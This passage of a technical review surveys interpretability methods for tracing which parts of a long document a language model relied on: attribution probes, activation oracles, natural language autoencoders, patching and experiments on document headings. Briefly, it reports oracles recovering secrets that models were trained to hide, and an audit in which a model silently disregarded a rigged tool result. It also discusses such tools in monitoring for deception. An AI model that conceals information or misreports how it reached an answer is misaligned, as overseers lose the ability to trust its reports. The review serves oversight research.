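|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jevidence | 88.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 85.1 |
| ContextCite, 128 masks | 79.2 | 86.4 | 81.2 | 87.1 |
| Leave-one-out | 62.9 | 78.4 | 73.2 | 80.4 |
| AT2 | 41.5 | 54.9 | 45.3 | 67.3 |
| Keyword search | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Random order | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Jevidence beat leave-one-out on 20 of the 24 models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The four exceptions were all Qwen3 models without the extra training. Jevidence also found more of the marked units. On the tuned Gemma model, its top five included 85.0% of them, compared with 68.3% for leave-one-out. Jevidence added 2% to 7% to the time of a normal run, while leave-one-out took more than 30 times as long and ContextCite took about 70 to 90 times as long.

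ContextCite remained ahead on both large Qwen models. On the tuned model, its lead came entirely from the financial reports, where Jevidence scored 69.3%. Jevidence would have scored 93.5% there with seven preceding tokens instead of eight, so the probe can be sensitive to a small choice users would have to make in advance.

AT2's low scores are weak evidence of how well it works in its usual setting. It was designed to average attention over a written answer, but a System One model doesn't write one, so Cheng and colleagues had to use only the last token of the prompt. The tokens just before it carried most of the useful signal. Using those tokens instead of the last one raised the average score across eight models from 63.1% to 83.5%.

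### Why the probe beats the scores it learned from

It seems odd that a probe trained only on leave-one-out effects should agree with annotators better than the effects themselves. Cheng and colleagues looked into this by running each test question twice more, once without any of the marked units and once with only those units. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

- Deleting a single marked unit lowers the answer's probability by at least 0.05. Jevidence leads leave-one-out by just 1.2 points on the tuned Gemma model and 4.6 on the untuned one.
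- Only deleting all the marked units together has that effect.
- Other parts of the document contain the evidence too, so the answer survives without the marked units.
- The remaining questions, most of which the model can answer without the document.

In the last three groups, Jevidence leads by 20 to 30 points on the tuned model and 34 to 42 on the other. In these groups, deleting any single marked unit makes little difference, so leave-one-out's ranking depends largely on tiny fluctuations. The probe can still use what it learned from clearer questions. If certain heads usually attend to a passage whose deletion matters, the probe gives a high score to any passage those heads attend to, whether or not deleting it matters for the current question. It would probably rank X highly even with the schedule in place, which leave-one-out fails to do.

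The same tendency makes Jevidence's results weak evidence that the model used a passage. When the model can answer without the document, a method that traces causes should return no passage, or return one only with low confidence. Jevidence still tends to return the passage that annotators marked, and the test counts this as a success. Some of its advantage over leave-one-out therefore comes from questions where the marked passage may not have caused the answer.

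Its results on wrong answers raise the same problem. The untuned Gemma-4-12B got 578 of the test questions wrong, and Jevidence's top unit was still a marked one in 85.1% of them, compared with 89.9% when the model was right. If a model wrongly tells the landlord that she must give 60 days' notice because it took the figure from N, then N caused the answer, while X supports the correct one. Leave-one-out would point to N and be scored as wrong, while a method that pointed to X would be scored as right. The model may instead have attended to X and then misused it, as Zeng and colleagues suspected of the models they tested on page images. Agreement with annotators doesn't show which of these happened.

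Cheng and colleagues also rewrote 550 of the financial questions so that each proposed a value and asked whether it was correct. The value was the true one, a plausible wrong one, or the letter x. Jevidence found the marked evidence about equally well in all three versions, whereas leave-one-out did much worse with the wrong value or the x, in some cases by 60% or more. They call this robustness, which is a fair description for a tool that finds relevant text. But a model can reject "x" as a financial figure without reading the report. If it did, deleting the evidence should have no effect, and the low leave-one-out scores would be correct.

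Agreement with annotators reveals little about the model's decision. Locate, a tool from the company Perplexity, learned to find relevant text from labelled examples, and it runs separately from the decision. On Perplexity's 27-billion-parameter model, annotators had marked Locate's top unit 90.9% of the time, compared with 91.3% for Jevidence's. A method can therefore score above 90% on this test without any information from the run that produced the answer.

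None of this contradicts the goal of Cheng and colleagues, who say they want to find information relevant to the question, not information that influenced the prediction. Relevant information may well be more useful to a landlord who needs to check an answer quickly.

To find what caused the answer, a researcher could use Jevidence to choose candidate units and then delete them in combination. If its top four units were D, X, the schedule's copy of X, and N, testing every combination would take only 16 runs, and four of those would delete both copies of X.

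## Reading the evidence out of hidden states

Deleting D can show that the answer depended on the definition of arrears, but not how the model used it. If the model attached the 30-day threshold to the word "arrears" while it processed section 9, the hidden states there should contain some trace of the threshold. Researchers look for such traces with probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text from a hidden state. More recently, they have trained language models to describe hidden states in English.

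### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model has located the relevant passage by the time it starts to answer. We collect documents that each have a question and one relevant passage in a known position. We run the model on all of them and save the last token's hidden state x at a chosen layer. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a bias b for every possible position, and it turns x into probabilities:

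P(position k | x) = exp(w_k · x + b_k) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · x + b_j)

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the average of −log P(correct position | x), while the language model stays fixed. We then test the probe on new documents. We usually train a separate probe for each layer.

If the probe does well, a simple formula can recover the position from the hidden state, but the model may not have computed the position itself. A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, and a flexible probe with enough examples may learn to do the task on its own. Researchers therefore use *control tasks*, such as training the same probe to predict arbitrary labels, like a random number assigned to each word, or training it on a model with random weights. The probe's accuracy is evidence about the trained model only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy on the control.

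Even a large margin over the control does not show that the model uses the information. For example, a probe could probably detect from the hidden states whether a lease uses British or American spelling, even though spelling is irrelevant to a question about how much notice the tenant gets.

### Locating the passage and still answering wrongly

In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained probes of this kind on two tasks. In one, the prompt contained 100 key-value pairs of random strings, and the model had to return the value for a given key. In the other, the prompt contained 30 documents, one of which answered a question. The probes had to predict the position of the right pair or document. Random guessing would be correct 1% of the time for pairs and about 3% for documents.

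On the key-value task, there was always a layer whose probe identified the position almost perfectly, even when the model returned the wrong value or output that the key was missing. On the documents, the best layer's probe was right more often than the model's answer, wherever the relevant document appeared. Lu and colleagues call this "know but don't tell".

The probes also showed at which layer the position became readable. On the key-value task, probe accuracy rose through the early layers and was perfect by layer 13, though it took more layers when the pair was in the middle of the prompt. On the document task, probe accuracy for the middle positions peaked and then fell. In a repeat of that task with up to 50 documents, the model answered correctly less often for positions where probe accuracy peaked at a later layer. It's unclear whether locating a document late causes the errors,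 because some positions may make a document harder both to locate and to answer from.

A control task would probably add little to the key-value result. The test strings were random and absent from the probe's training data. The probe received only one vector from the end of the prompt, so it couldn't have compared the requested key with 100 pairs. The model must have done the matching in its earlier layers.

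The gap between the probe and the model's answer is harder to interpret. The probe was trained on labelled examples and chose from a fixed list of positions, while the model had to write out an answer without that help. The probe also only had to find the position of the evidence, and the last hidden state might identify section 9 of the lease as the relevant one without containing the number 14. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can encode the location and still fail to use it to produce an answer.

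They tested small open models of the time, mainly Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, so the accuracy figures are a poor guide to current models. Later work, such as Zeng and colleagues' study of page images, has found similar gaps with other methods.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age group, an essay writer's native language or the period of a book. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate with English descriptions of its own hidden states than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate from the text alone, which left less for such descriptions to add. This suggests that the advantage of descriptions over text shrinks as models improve, although none of the three questions involved finding a passage.

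### Recovering a reasoning tree

A probe for one position can't represent a path from D to X. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces MechanisticProbe, a method meant to recover the whole structure. Like Jevidence, it reads attention weights instead of hidden states. It looks for a *reasoning tree*, in which each statement has a height. In the lease, D would be at height 0 and X at height 1, because X applies only after D determines whether the tenant is in arrears. N would not be in the tree.

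A model computes millions of attention weights for even a short text, so Hou and colleagues cut them down in several steps:

- They keep only the attention from the end of the prompt, meaning the last token in a list of numbers or the question's tokens in a text.
- They average over all the heads in each layer.
- In a text, they average over the tokens of each statement and take the highest value among the question's tokens.
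- In LLaMA, the larger of their two models, they drop the layers that it can do without, which is 13 to 18 of its 32.

This leaves one number per layer for each statement. A nearest-neighbour classifier then compares these numbers with labelled examples and copies the label of the most similar ones. It does this once to decide whether a statement is useful, and again to assign a height to each useful statement. Hou and colleagues chose such a simple classifier so that the probe would learn as little as possible by itself. As a control, they ran it on a model with random weights. If F is the classifier's F1 score on the real model and F₀ its score on the random one, then

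probing score = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

For example, if F is 0.8 and F₀ is 0.6, the probing score is 0.5, so the result from the real model's attention is halfway between the control's result and a perfect one.

They tested GPT-2 on finding the k-th smallest of 16 numbers, and LLaMA-7B on two sets of written questions. ProofWriter questions ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and ARC questions come from school science exams. These are some of the results, with all figures out of 100:

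| Model and task | Correct answers | Score for finding useful statements | Score for their heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, third-smallest number, untrained on the task | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-2, third-smallest number, trained on the task | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 4 statements | 95 | 45 | 93 |
| LLaMA, ProofWriter, 24 statements | 86 | 9 | 80 |
| LLaMA trained on ProofWriter, 12 statements | 100 | 33 | 93 |
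| LLaMA, ARC | 56 | 97 | 62 |

In the GPT-2 rows, the tree appears in the attention weights only once the model can do the task, as one would hope. LLaMA's results are less consistent. With 24 statements, the probe was barely better than the control at finding the useful ones, yet LLaMA still answered 86% of the questions correctly. Averaging over heads may explain the probe's low score, because a few heads could select the right statements without changing the average much. On ARC, the probe found the useful statements almost perfectly, but LLaMA got 44% of the answers wrong. This looks more like Lu and colleagues' finding, in which the model located the evidence but still answered incorrectly.

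Hou and colleagues also applied the probe layer by layer. It could identify the useful statements from LLaMA's attention by about layer 2, but their heights only in the middle layers. GPT-2 attended to the k smallest numbers in its lower layers and selected the kth smallest around layer 10 of 12.

Hou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 needed this attention by removing some of its heads. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular rank lowered accuracy substantially, while removing the 40% that focused most on particular positions in the list made little difference. They conclude that the model reasons by following the tree, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because any procedure for finding the third-smallest number would need heads that respond to the size of numbers.

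For LLaMA, the researchers measured correlations instead. Across random samples of ProofWriter questions, accuracy correlated at 0.71 with the score for heights and only 0.27 with the score for finding useful statements. They also altered one irrelevant statement per question by adding that it was false. Accuracy fell by around 10% where the height score was below 0.7 and rose by around 4% where it was high. Easy questions might produce both clear attention and robust answers, so these results don't show that LLaMA used the tree.

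### Putting hidden states into words

A probe answers one question, which researchers have to choose before they train it. An *activation oracle* is a language model that accepts hidden states as input and answers any question about them. (Activation is another word for an internal state of a network.) Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, write a prompt with one placeholder token for each saved hidden state, followed by the question. As the oracle processes a placeholder, they add the saved vector v to the oracle's own hidden state h, rescaled to the same length:

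h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The oracle doesn't receive the text that produced v. It learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions that the original model had received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the answer is up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the saved states.

The oracles did well on models trained to conceal something. With models that hinted at a secret word but never stated it, an oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internal states. An oracle may simply reconstruct the input text and answer from that. To check, Karvonen and colleagues trained facts about fictional people into a model and then gave the model only a name. Oracles for open models recovered about 14% of the facts, and one for Claude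 Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%, so oracles can extract some information that the input doesn't contain. However, their answers are often wrong and give no indication of uncertainty.

For the lease, a researcher could give an oracle the hidden state at "arrears" in section 9 and ask how late the rent must be. The oracle might answer "30 days" only because that figure is typical. Changing D's threshold to something unusual, such as 37 days, would make a better test.

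*Natural language autoencoders* describe a hidden state without being asked a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* turns a hidden state h into a description z, and the *reconstructor* tries to recover h from z alone. Training both together minimises the average of

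‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

The share of variance explained measures how accurately the hidden states are reconstructed. It is 0 for always guessing the average hidden state and 1 for a perfect reconstruction, and it reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

This objective does not require z to be true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions in English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the preceding text, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point.

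The descriptions still contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. This makes the descriptions less useful for the lease example, where the answer depends on an exact number of days. A description might reliably indicate that a hidden state concerns overdue rent and still get that number wrong.

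One case from their audit of Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to tracing evidence. The model had to use a tool to do a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then went back to that result. A separate method, which estimates how internal features influence an output, supported this account. A user asking about a document would similarly want to know whether the answer came from the supplied text or from the model itself. But this is a single case, and the descriptions needed the second method to confirm them.

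### Whether the descriptions are true of the computation

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully reconstructing a hidden state from a description can't show that the description is right about what the state does. They imagine a description with two parts. The first lists apologetic words that trigger the state, such as "sorry", and the second explains the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to identify the state, in which case replacing the explanation with a false one could leave the reconstruction just as accurate.

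Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that these were all claims about the input text, so the test has no bearing on claims about the model's reasoning. They also point out that if training penalised false claims, the number of such claims should fall during training, but it stayed roughly level. Their argument about the training objective seems correct, but it doesn't settle whether the descriptions are useful in practice, which two studies from 2026 have tested.

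In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected responses from real conversations and edited the prompts to see what changed them. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some edits had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and others by no more than 15.

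Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that breaks a hidden state into labelled features. None of them improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the text in question and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Opus already had the whole conversation, so a tool could help only by adding something that a very capable reader would miss. The result suggests that the descriptions add little when the question is which piece of text made a difference, but it doesn't show that they were false.

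Bazzani and Mossing used a simpler test. They gave Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the final square to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to decide from a description of the hidden state at that square whether Qwen had been misled. The descriptions became more useful to the judge only during the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes they made to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

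One of those changes was a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims about the text. It made such claims substantially more accurate, but the judge got no better at recognising when the square had misled Qwen. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction, since a description can become more accurate about the input without explaining any better what caused the answer.

None of these experiments tested whether an oracle or an autoencoder can find the passage in a long document that a model used for its answer. The experiments with the misleading square and the prompt edits came closest, and their results were discouraging.

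Anthropic is nevertheless putting more effort into such tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to inspect their internal states. Tools that translate those states into text already support some of the company's monitoring, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Monitoring for misbehaviour can also work with less precise descriptions than evidence tracing needs, because a recurring theme of deception is enough to justify a closer look. Evidence tracing has to establish whether the model used D, and a recurring theme of overdue rent doesn't settle that.

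### Changing the state to see whether the answer follows

To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes. They can do this for the lease with activation patching. Suppose a model answers "14 days" with the original definition and "60 days" when D sets the threshold at 90 days. Researchers save the hidden state at "arrears" in section 9 from a run with the 90-day lease and copy it into the same place in a run with the original lease. The leases differ only in D, so any difference between the two hidden states must come from D. If the answer changes to "60 days", the model used the definition, and information from it passed through this hidden state.

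Suppose a probe can read a threshold of 30, stated in the document, from one of the model's hidden states. To test whether the model uses this information, we can shift the hidden state along the probe's direction just far enough that the probe reads 90 instead. If this shift changes the model's answer but a random shift of the same size does not, the probe has found information that the model uses.

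Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar by editing a description of a hidden state. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a system prompt that said even numbers earned a reward, and a user message that asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number. They then changed only the word "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the original state. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Because only that word changed, the edit probably didn't work just by making the words in the new description more likely.

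Šekrst and Geld object that this shows only that the state affects the choice, not that it represents a belief about rewards. The weaker conclusion is enough for tracing evidence. If a researcher changes "30 days" to "90 days" in a description and the answer changes from 14 to 60, that is good evidence that the model used the threshold, because the edit doesn't mention 60. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used D by another route, such as attending to section 1 directly from the last token.

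## Whether the path follows headings, sections and paragraphs

A lawyer looking up the notice period for a tenant in arrears would probably scan the lease's headings, turn to the section on arrears, and check the definitions in section 1. A language model receives the lease as one long sequence of tokens, in which a heading is just another short line. It might use the heading above the clause to find the notice period, or it might match "arrears" in the question with "arrears" in the clause without using the heading.

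There are three different claims one could make about a model and the structure of a document:

- **Representation:** the model's hidden states contain the structure, such as the fact that X belongs to section 9.
- **Attention:** the structure changes where the model reads. For example, tokens in section 9 might attend less to section 8 than to equally distant text in their own section.
- **Route:** the model uses the structure to reach the answer, so wrong headings could lead it to N instead of X.

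A model could represent every section correctly, and attend differently across section boundaries, without using either to answer a question about notice.

### Probing for sections and paragraphs

In *Document Structure in Long-Document Transformers*, Buchmann, Eichler and colleagues (2024) tested whether two models, LED (2020) and LongT5 (2022), represent document structure. They converted 2,499 research papers into trees, with the title at the root, headings below it, and paragraphs below the headings. They then trained linear probes to read seven properties of these trees from the models' hidden states.

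They used two controls. In one, the model read each heading or paragraph alone, without the rest of the paper. In the other, they gave the model random weights, except in the layer that turns tokens into vectors. These are the probes' accuracies for LongT5, in per cent:

| Property | Whole paper | Element alone | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section heading, subsection heading or paragraph | 95.3 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
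| Position among the elements under the same heading | 92.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Depth in the tree | 87.9 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Whether one element is directly above another | 86.1 | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Whether one element is above another at any level | 89.4 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| Whether two elements are under the same heading | 65.9 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| Number of steps between two elements | 43.0 | 34.7 | 33.5 |

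LED's results were similar. The probes beat both controls on every property, but by widely varying margins. Reading the whole paper helps greatly with identifying an element's position under its heading, but adds only 2.3 points for identifying whether one element is directly above another. A model would need the latter to know that X belongs under a heading about arrears.

The probe's design may explain some of this. For two elements with vectors x and y, a linear probe computes

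score = u · x + v · y + b

where u, v and b come from training. Each element adds its own term, so the probe can't directly check whether the two belong together. It can recognise that x looks like a heading and y like a paragraph, which is enough to reject many wrong pairs. Buchmann and colleagues were surprised that the probes did so badly at telling whether two elements share a heading, since the parents of both would settle it. The formula suggests a simple reason: two paragraphs usually look alike, and only a comparison between them could show whether they share a heading. The 65.9% may therefore understate what LongT5 represents, while the 86.1% may owe little to knowing which heading a paragraph belongs to.

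Buchmann and colleagues also gave the models information about document structure, either by putting a marker before each element to show its type or depth, or by adding the same information to the token vectors. They then trained the models further. Probe scores rose for all seven properties, although a probe for depth is almost certain to succeed when a marker already shows the depth.

The effect on answers was smaller. On QASPER, a set of readers' questions about research papers, the best of nine versions raised LED's F1 from 36.8 to 39.1. The same version lowered LongT5's F1 from 45.9 to 44.7, and the best version for LongT5 raised it only to 46.8. Markers helped more with finding the evidence paragraphs, raising LongT5's score from 52.1 to 56.1. An identical separator before every element, which shows only where each one begins, raised it to 54.1. On reports of clinical trials, separators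 alone accounted for 5.3 points of LED's 5.5-point gain in finding evidence and 5.5 points of LongT5's 6.8-point gain. Most of the benefit seems to have come from marking where elements begin, and less from marking what kind of element each one is.

LED versions that scored better on the "directly above" probe also tended to answer better, with a correlation of 0.43. Buchmann and colleagues conclude that the improved representation produced the better answers. However, the markers could have improved the probe scores and the answers independently, and LongT5 showed almost no correlation between the two (−0.01).

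Both models are much older than the ones people now use for long documents. Their encoders let a token receive information from the text before and after it, so a heading's hidden state can contain information about the clauses below it. In the models described earlier, a heading can influence the clauses that follow, but its hidden state can't contain information about them.

Newer evidence suggests that language models can represent a hierarchy and use it. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave models artificial tasks that involved moving through a tree, and found small parts of the hidden states that encoded depth and distance. Removing those parts worsened performance. They found a weaker version of this in mathematical reasoning, but didn't test headings in documents.

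### Moving a paragraph boundary

A paragraph boundary is hard to change without changing the text, because a line break is a token. Xiang (2026), in *Paragraph Boundaries Are Not White Space*, avoided this problem by building small models that receive paragraph numbers separately from the text. A standard model represents a token's position as a single count from the start of the text. Xiang's models use three numbers, so the fifth token of the fourth sentence of the third paragraph is at (3, 4, 5). Changing the first number moves the token to another paragraph without changing the words or their order.

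When Xiang assigned the second sentence of "This is what I love. You are the reason." to a new paragraph, attention from "You" to the first sentence fell sharply. Joining or splitting paragraphs also changed attention across three collections of text. An invented boundary had about as much effect as a real one in Wikipedia articles and web pages, and a larger effect in Python code.

To measure how strongly boundaries reduce attention, Xiang first removed the effect of distance, since tokens usually attend less to text further away:

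adjusted attention = log (average attention) − (β₀ + β₁ × distance in tokens)

He then compared pairs of tokens in different paragraphs with equally distant pairs in the same paragraph. As a control, he trained identical models on random paragraph numbers that changed at every training step. The table gives the largest reduction on the fitted curve, with the logarithms converted to percentages:

| Text | True paragraph numbers | Random paragraph numbers |
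|---|---|---|
| Python code | −0.772 (54% less attention) | −0.238 (21%) |
| Wikipedia | −0.481 (38%) | −0.220 (20%) |
| Web pages | −0.305 (26%) | −0.326 (28%) |

Much of the reduction therefore has nothing to do with real paragraphs. True numbers had a clearly larger effect in code and Wikipedia articles, but made no detectable difference in web pages. In all three cases, the models predicted text less accurately when Xiang replaced the true numbers with random ones after training, so they had learned something from the true numbers.

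The experiment shows that a model with a separate input for paragraph numbers uses that input. Ordinary language models have no such input and have to infer paragraphs from line breaks and wording. Xiang's models also had only eight layers and a limit of 1,024 tokens, and they didn't answer questions.

For ordinary models, the evidence comes from experiments that change the separators. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a list of keys and values and asked for the value of one key. Separating the entries with line breaks instead of spaces raised attention to the right key by 25%. *SepSeq* (2026) reports that separators inserted into long sequences of numbers attract attention and reduce attention to earlier segments. Both interventions change the tokens as well as the boundaries, so they can't separate the effects of the two as cleanly as Xiang's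 can.

Layout can also draw attention to the wrong place. *The Power of Order* (2026) gives an example in which a model answered a question about sports attendance from a table and attended mostly to the correct row. After the researchers rearranged the table in a way chosen to cause an error, the model attended most to cells in unrelated rows. They take this as a sign that the layout misdirected the model's search for evidence. But they measured attention from the tokens of the answer, and a model writing a wrong answer may attend to the wrong row simply because it is copying from that row.

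### Structured text beside a page image

A page image shows headings and columns, but software that extracts the text often discards them. In *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether restoring this structure helps. They had a model rewrite each page in LaTeX, a typesetting language that marks titles, tables and figures, and supplied this text along with the image.

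On MMLongBench-Doc, a set of questions about long PDFs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 38.9% with images alone to 43.5% with images and LaTeX. Plain extracted text lowered it slightly. Liu and colleagues compared the model's attention to the images in 370 cases. With images alone, the model attended heavily to the borders and showed no clear focus. Adding LaTeX shifted some of its attention from the borders to the text, tables and charts.

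They conclude that structured text improves answers by focusing attention, but they didn't change the attention directly to see whether the answers changed too. The LaTeX also included text and data from charts, which they had asked the model to write out, so some of the improvement could come from having that information as text. When they removed the images, all four models did worse with LaTeX than with plain text, so marking the structure was not enough to help by itself. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy was 26.7% with LaTeX and 31.8% with plain text.

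### A path the model writes down

Another approach is to make the model write out its path before it answers. Xiang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *DocTrace* (a different Xiang), trained Qwen3-VL-8B to do this in three stages:

1. The model looks at small images of all the pages and chooses those likely to contain evidence.
2. A separate program divides the chosen pages into blocks, such as paragraphs, tables and charts, and gives each block an identifier.
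3. The model looks at these pages at full size and writes a graph of its evidence, followed by the answer.

Each node in the graph either cites a block or states a conclusion drawn from other nodes. For the lease, the graph might look like this:

| Node | Based on | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block containing D | Arrears means rent unpaid for more than 30 days |
| 2 | Block containing X | A tenant in arrears gets 14 days' notice |
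| 3 | Node 1 | A tenant 45 days late is in arrears |
| 4 | Nodes 2 and 3 | The landlord must give 14 days' notice |

The edges represent steps of reasoning. They don't record which section a block belongs to, so the graph can be complete without any headings.

The model learned to write graphs from examples that Gemini 3.1 Pro had generated and GPT-5.5 had checked. Further training rewarded correct answers and, with less weight, what Xiang and colleagues call graph faithfulness. That reward measures whether the graph is well formed and resembles the reference graph. A model can therefore earn it by writing the reasoning that Gemini would give, even if it computed its answer differently.

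The system answered 52.9% of MMLongBench-Doc questions correctly, up from 38.5% for the original model. Some of the gain came from the graph. In a version trained only on the examples, leaving out the graph lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.2% overall, and from 37.7% to 30.2% on questions that needed several pages. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did slightly better than the graph on single-page questions (53.2% against 51.7%) but worse on multi-page questions (34.8% against 37.7%).

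Xiang and colleagues report that 99.5% of the blocks cited in the graphs were "grounded", but this means only that the identifiers belonged to real blocks. A better check compares the cited pages with those marked by annotators, which gave an F1 of 72.5 over 813 questions. The pages chosen in the first stage had already scored 72.2. The graph can cite only those pages, so it could leave out some wrong ones but not include any that the first stage had missed.

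In the most informative check, Xiang and colleagues took questions the system had answered correctly, hid every block of the document that the graph cited, and ran the model again. The answer changed in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%). When they hid the same number of uncited blocks, it changed in 30 of 313 (9.6%). So the cited blocks usually included something the answer depended on.

This doesn't show that the model used every cited block, because the test hid all of them together. If the model wrote the graph above but used only X, the test would still count the graph as correct. The uncited blocks are also an easy control if most of them have nothing to do with the question. In the lease, N would be a harder control, because it is about notice but the answer doesn't depend on it.

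Even hiding the blocks one at a time would test only the nodes. The edge from node 1 to node 3 represents the claim that the model used the definition to decide whether the tenant was in arrears, then used that decision to choose the notice period. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their masking test doesn't establish that the model internally follows the graph.

### Swapping the lease's headings

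Some retrieval tools make the model's path go through headings, because they show it only a document's outline at first. In *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025), the model reads a tree of headings and decides which sections to open. *IntrAgent* (2026) describes a system that ranks sections by their headings. When the researchers replaced one paper's headings with near-gibberish that still contained a few useful words, the system still found the right section in the example they show. But we can learn little from these tools about a model that receives a whole lease at once and can go straight to the clauses.

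Headings affect language models in other tasks. Freeburg (2026), in *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, deleted headings from texts and found that five models became worse at predicting the prose that followed. Changing only the headings' notation made no difference. Deleting headings might hurt prediction because a heading marks a boundary, or because its words hint at what comes next.

Headings have not consistently helped models find facts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) wrote the same invented facts with Markdown headings, as plain lines, as prose and as tables, in texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Recall stayed close to perfect until roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Beyond that, the format could matter a great deal, and one model's recall differed by 48 percentage points between formats at 128,000 tokens. However, the best format for one model was sometimes the worst for another.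 Each question named something with a unique name in the text, so a model could find the facts by matching the name without using the headings.

The lease allows a more direct test. Suppose section 4, which contains N, has the heading "Notice to tenants", and section 9, which contains X, has the heading "Tenants in arrears". We swap these two headings and leave every clause where it is. We also add a clause, common in contracts, which says that headings don't affect the meaning of the agreement. The right answer is then still 14 days. As a control, we swap the headings of two irrelevant sections. These are the results we would expect:

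| Lease | If headings guide the model | If only the clauses matter |
|---|---|---|
| Original headings | 14 days | 14 days |
| Headings of sections 4 and 9 swapped | 60 days becomes more likely | 14 days |
| Two irrelevant headings swapped | 14 days | 14 days |

An unchanged answer would be hard to interpret, because X mentions a tenant in arrears. The model might normally use the heading but fall back on X's wording when the heading is wrong. We could therefore make a second lease in which X says only "The landlord may give 14 days' notice", and omit the clause about headings. Only the heading then connects X to arrears, so the swap should change the answer to 60 days. If the swap changes the answer in this lease but not in the first, the model can use headings but doesn't depend on them when the clause mentions arrears.

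If the swap changes the answer, we would still need to know how. N under "Tenants in arrears" looks like a statement that such tenants get 60 days, so the model might treat the heading as evidence rather than use it to find evidence. Activation patching could at least show the route by which the headings affect the answer, as it could for the definition of arrears. If the headings have the same number of tokens, every clause keeps its position, and researchers could copy the hidden states at N and X from the swapped lease into a run with the original. If the answer changes, the headings affected it by changing how the model represented the clauses. If it doesn't, the model probably read the headings directly when it processed the question or wrote the answer.

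Nobody appears to have published this experiment on a model that answers questions. Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) ran the nearest equivalent in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, which tested a search system that turns each passage into a vector and compares it with the question. They had a language model divide documents into sections and write headings for them. Then they put either the passage's own headings or headings from an unrelated document in front of each passage.

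The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a search places new evidence near the top of its results. On Wikipedia articles, it was 0.413 with the right headings and 0.403 with either the wrong headings or none. On research papers, it was 0.125 with the right headings, 0.109 with the wrong ones and 0.117 with none. The words in the headings therefore helped a little, and on research papers wrong headings were worse than none. Dividing the text at section boundaries instead of into pieces of fixed length helped more, adding 0.041 on Wikipedia articles and 0.019 on research papers.

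Kuehlkamp and colleagues also tried choosing the most relevant sections first, then searching within them for passages, much as the lawyer would. This lowered the scores by 0.033 and 0.015. The first step selected a section containing evidence for only 60% to 68% of the questions about Wikipedia and 17% to 20% of those about research papers. With the lease, such a search could select section 4 because it is about notice, and miss X.

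## How two passages are joined inside the network

To answer the lease question from the text, a model has to find D and X and combine them. If it answers without writing out its reasoning, it has to combine them within its layers. The question's tokens might collect "arrears" from section 1 and then use it to pick out section 9. Alternatively, the tokens of section 9 might collect the definition while the model is still processing the lease, so that the question needs only one lookup.

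### A two-hop lookup in three layers

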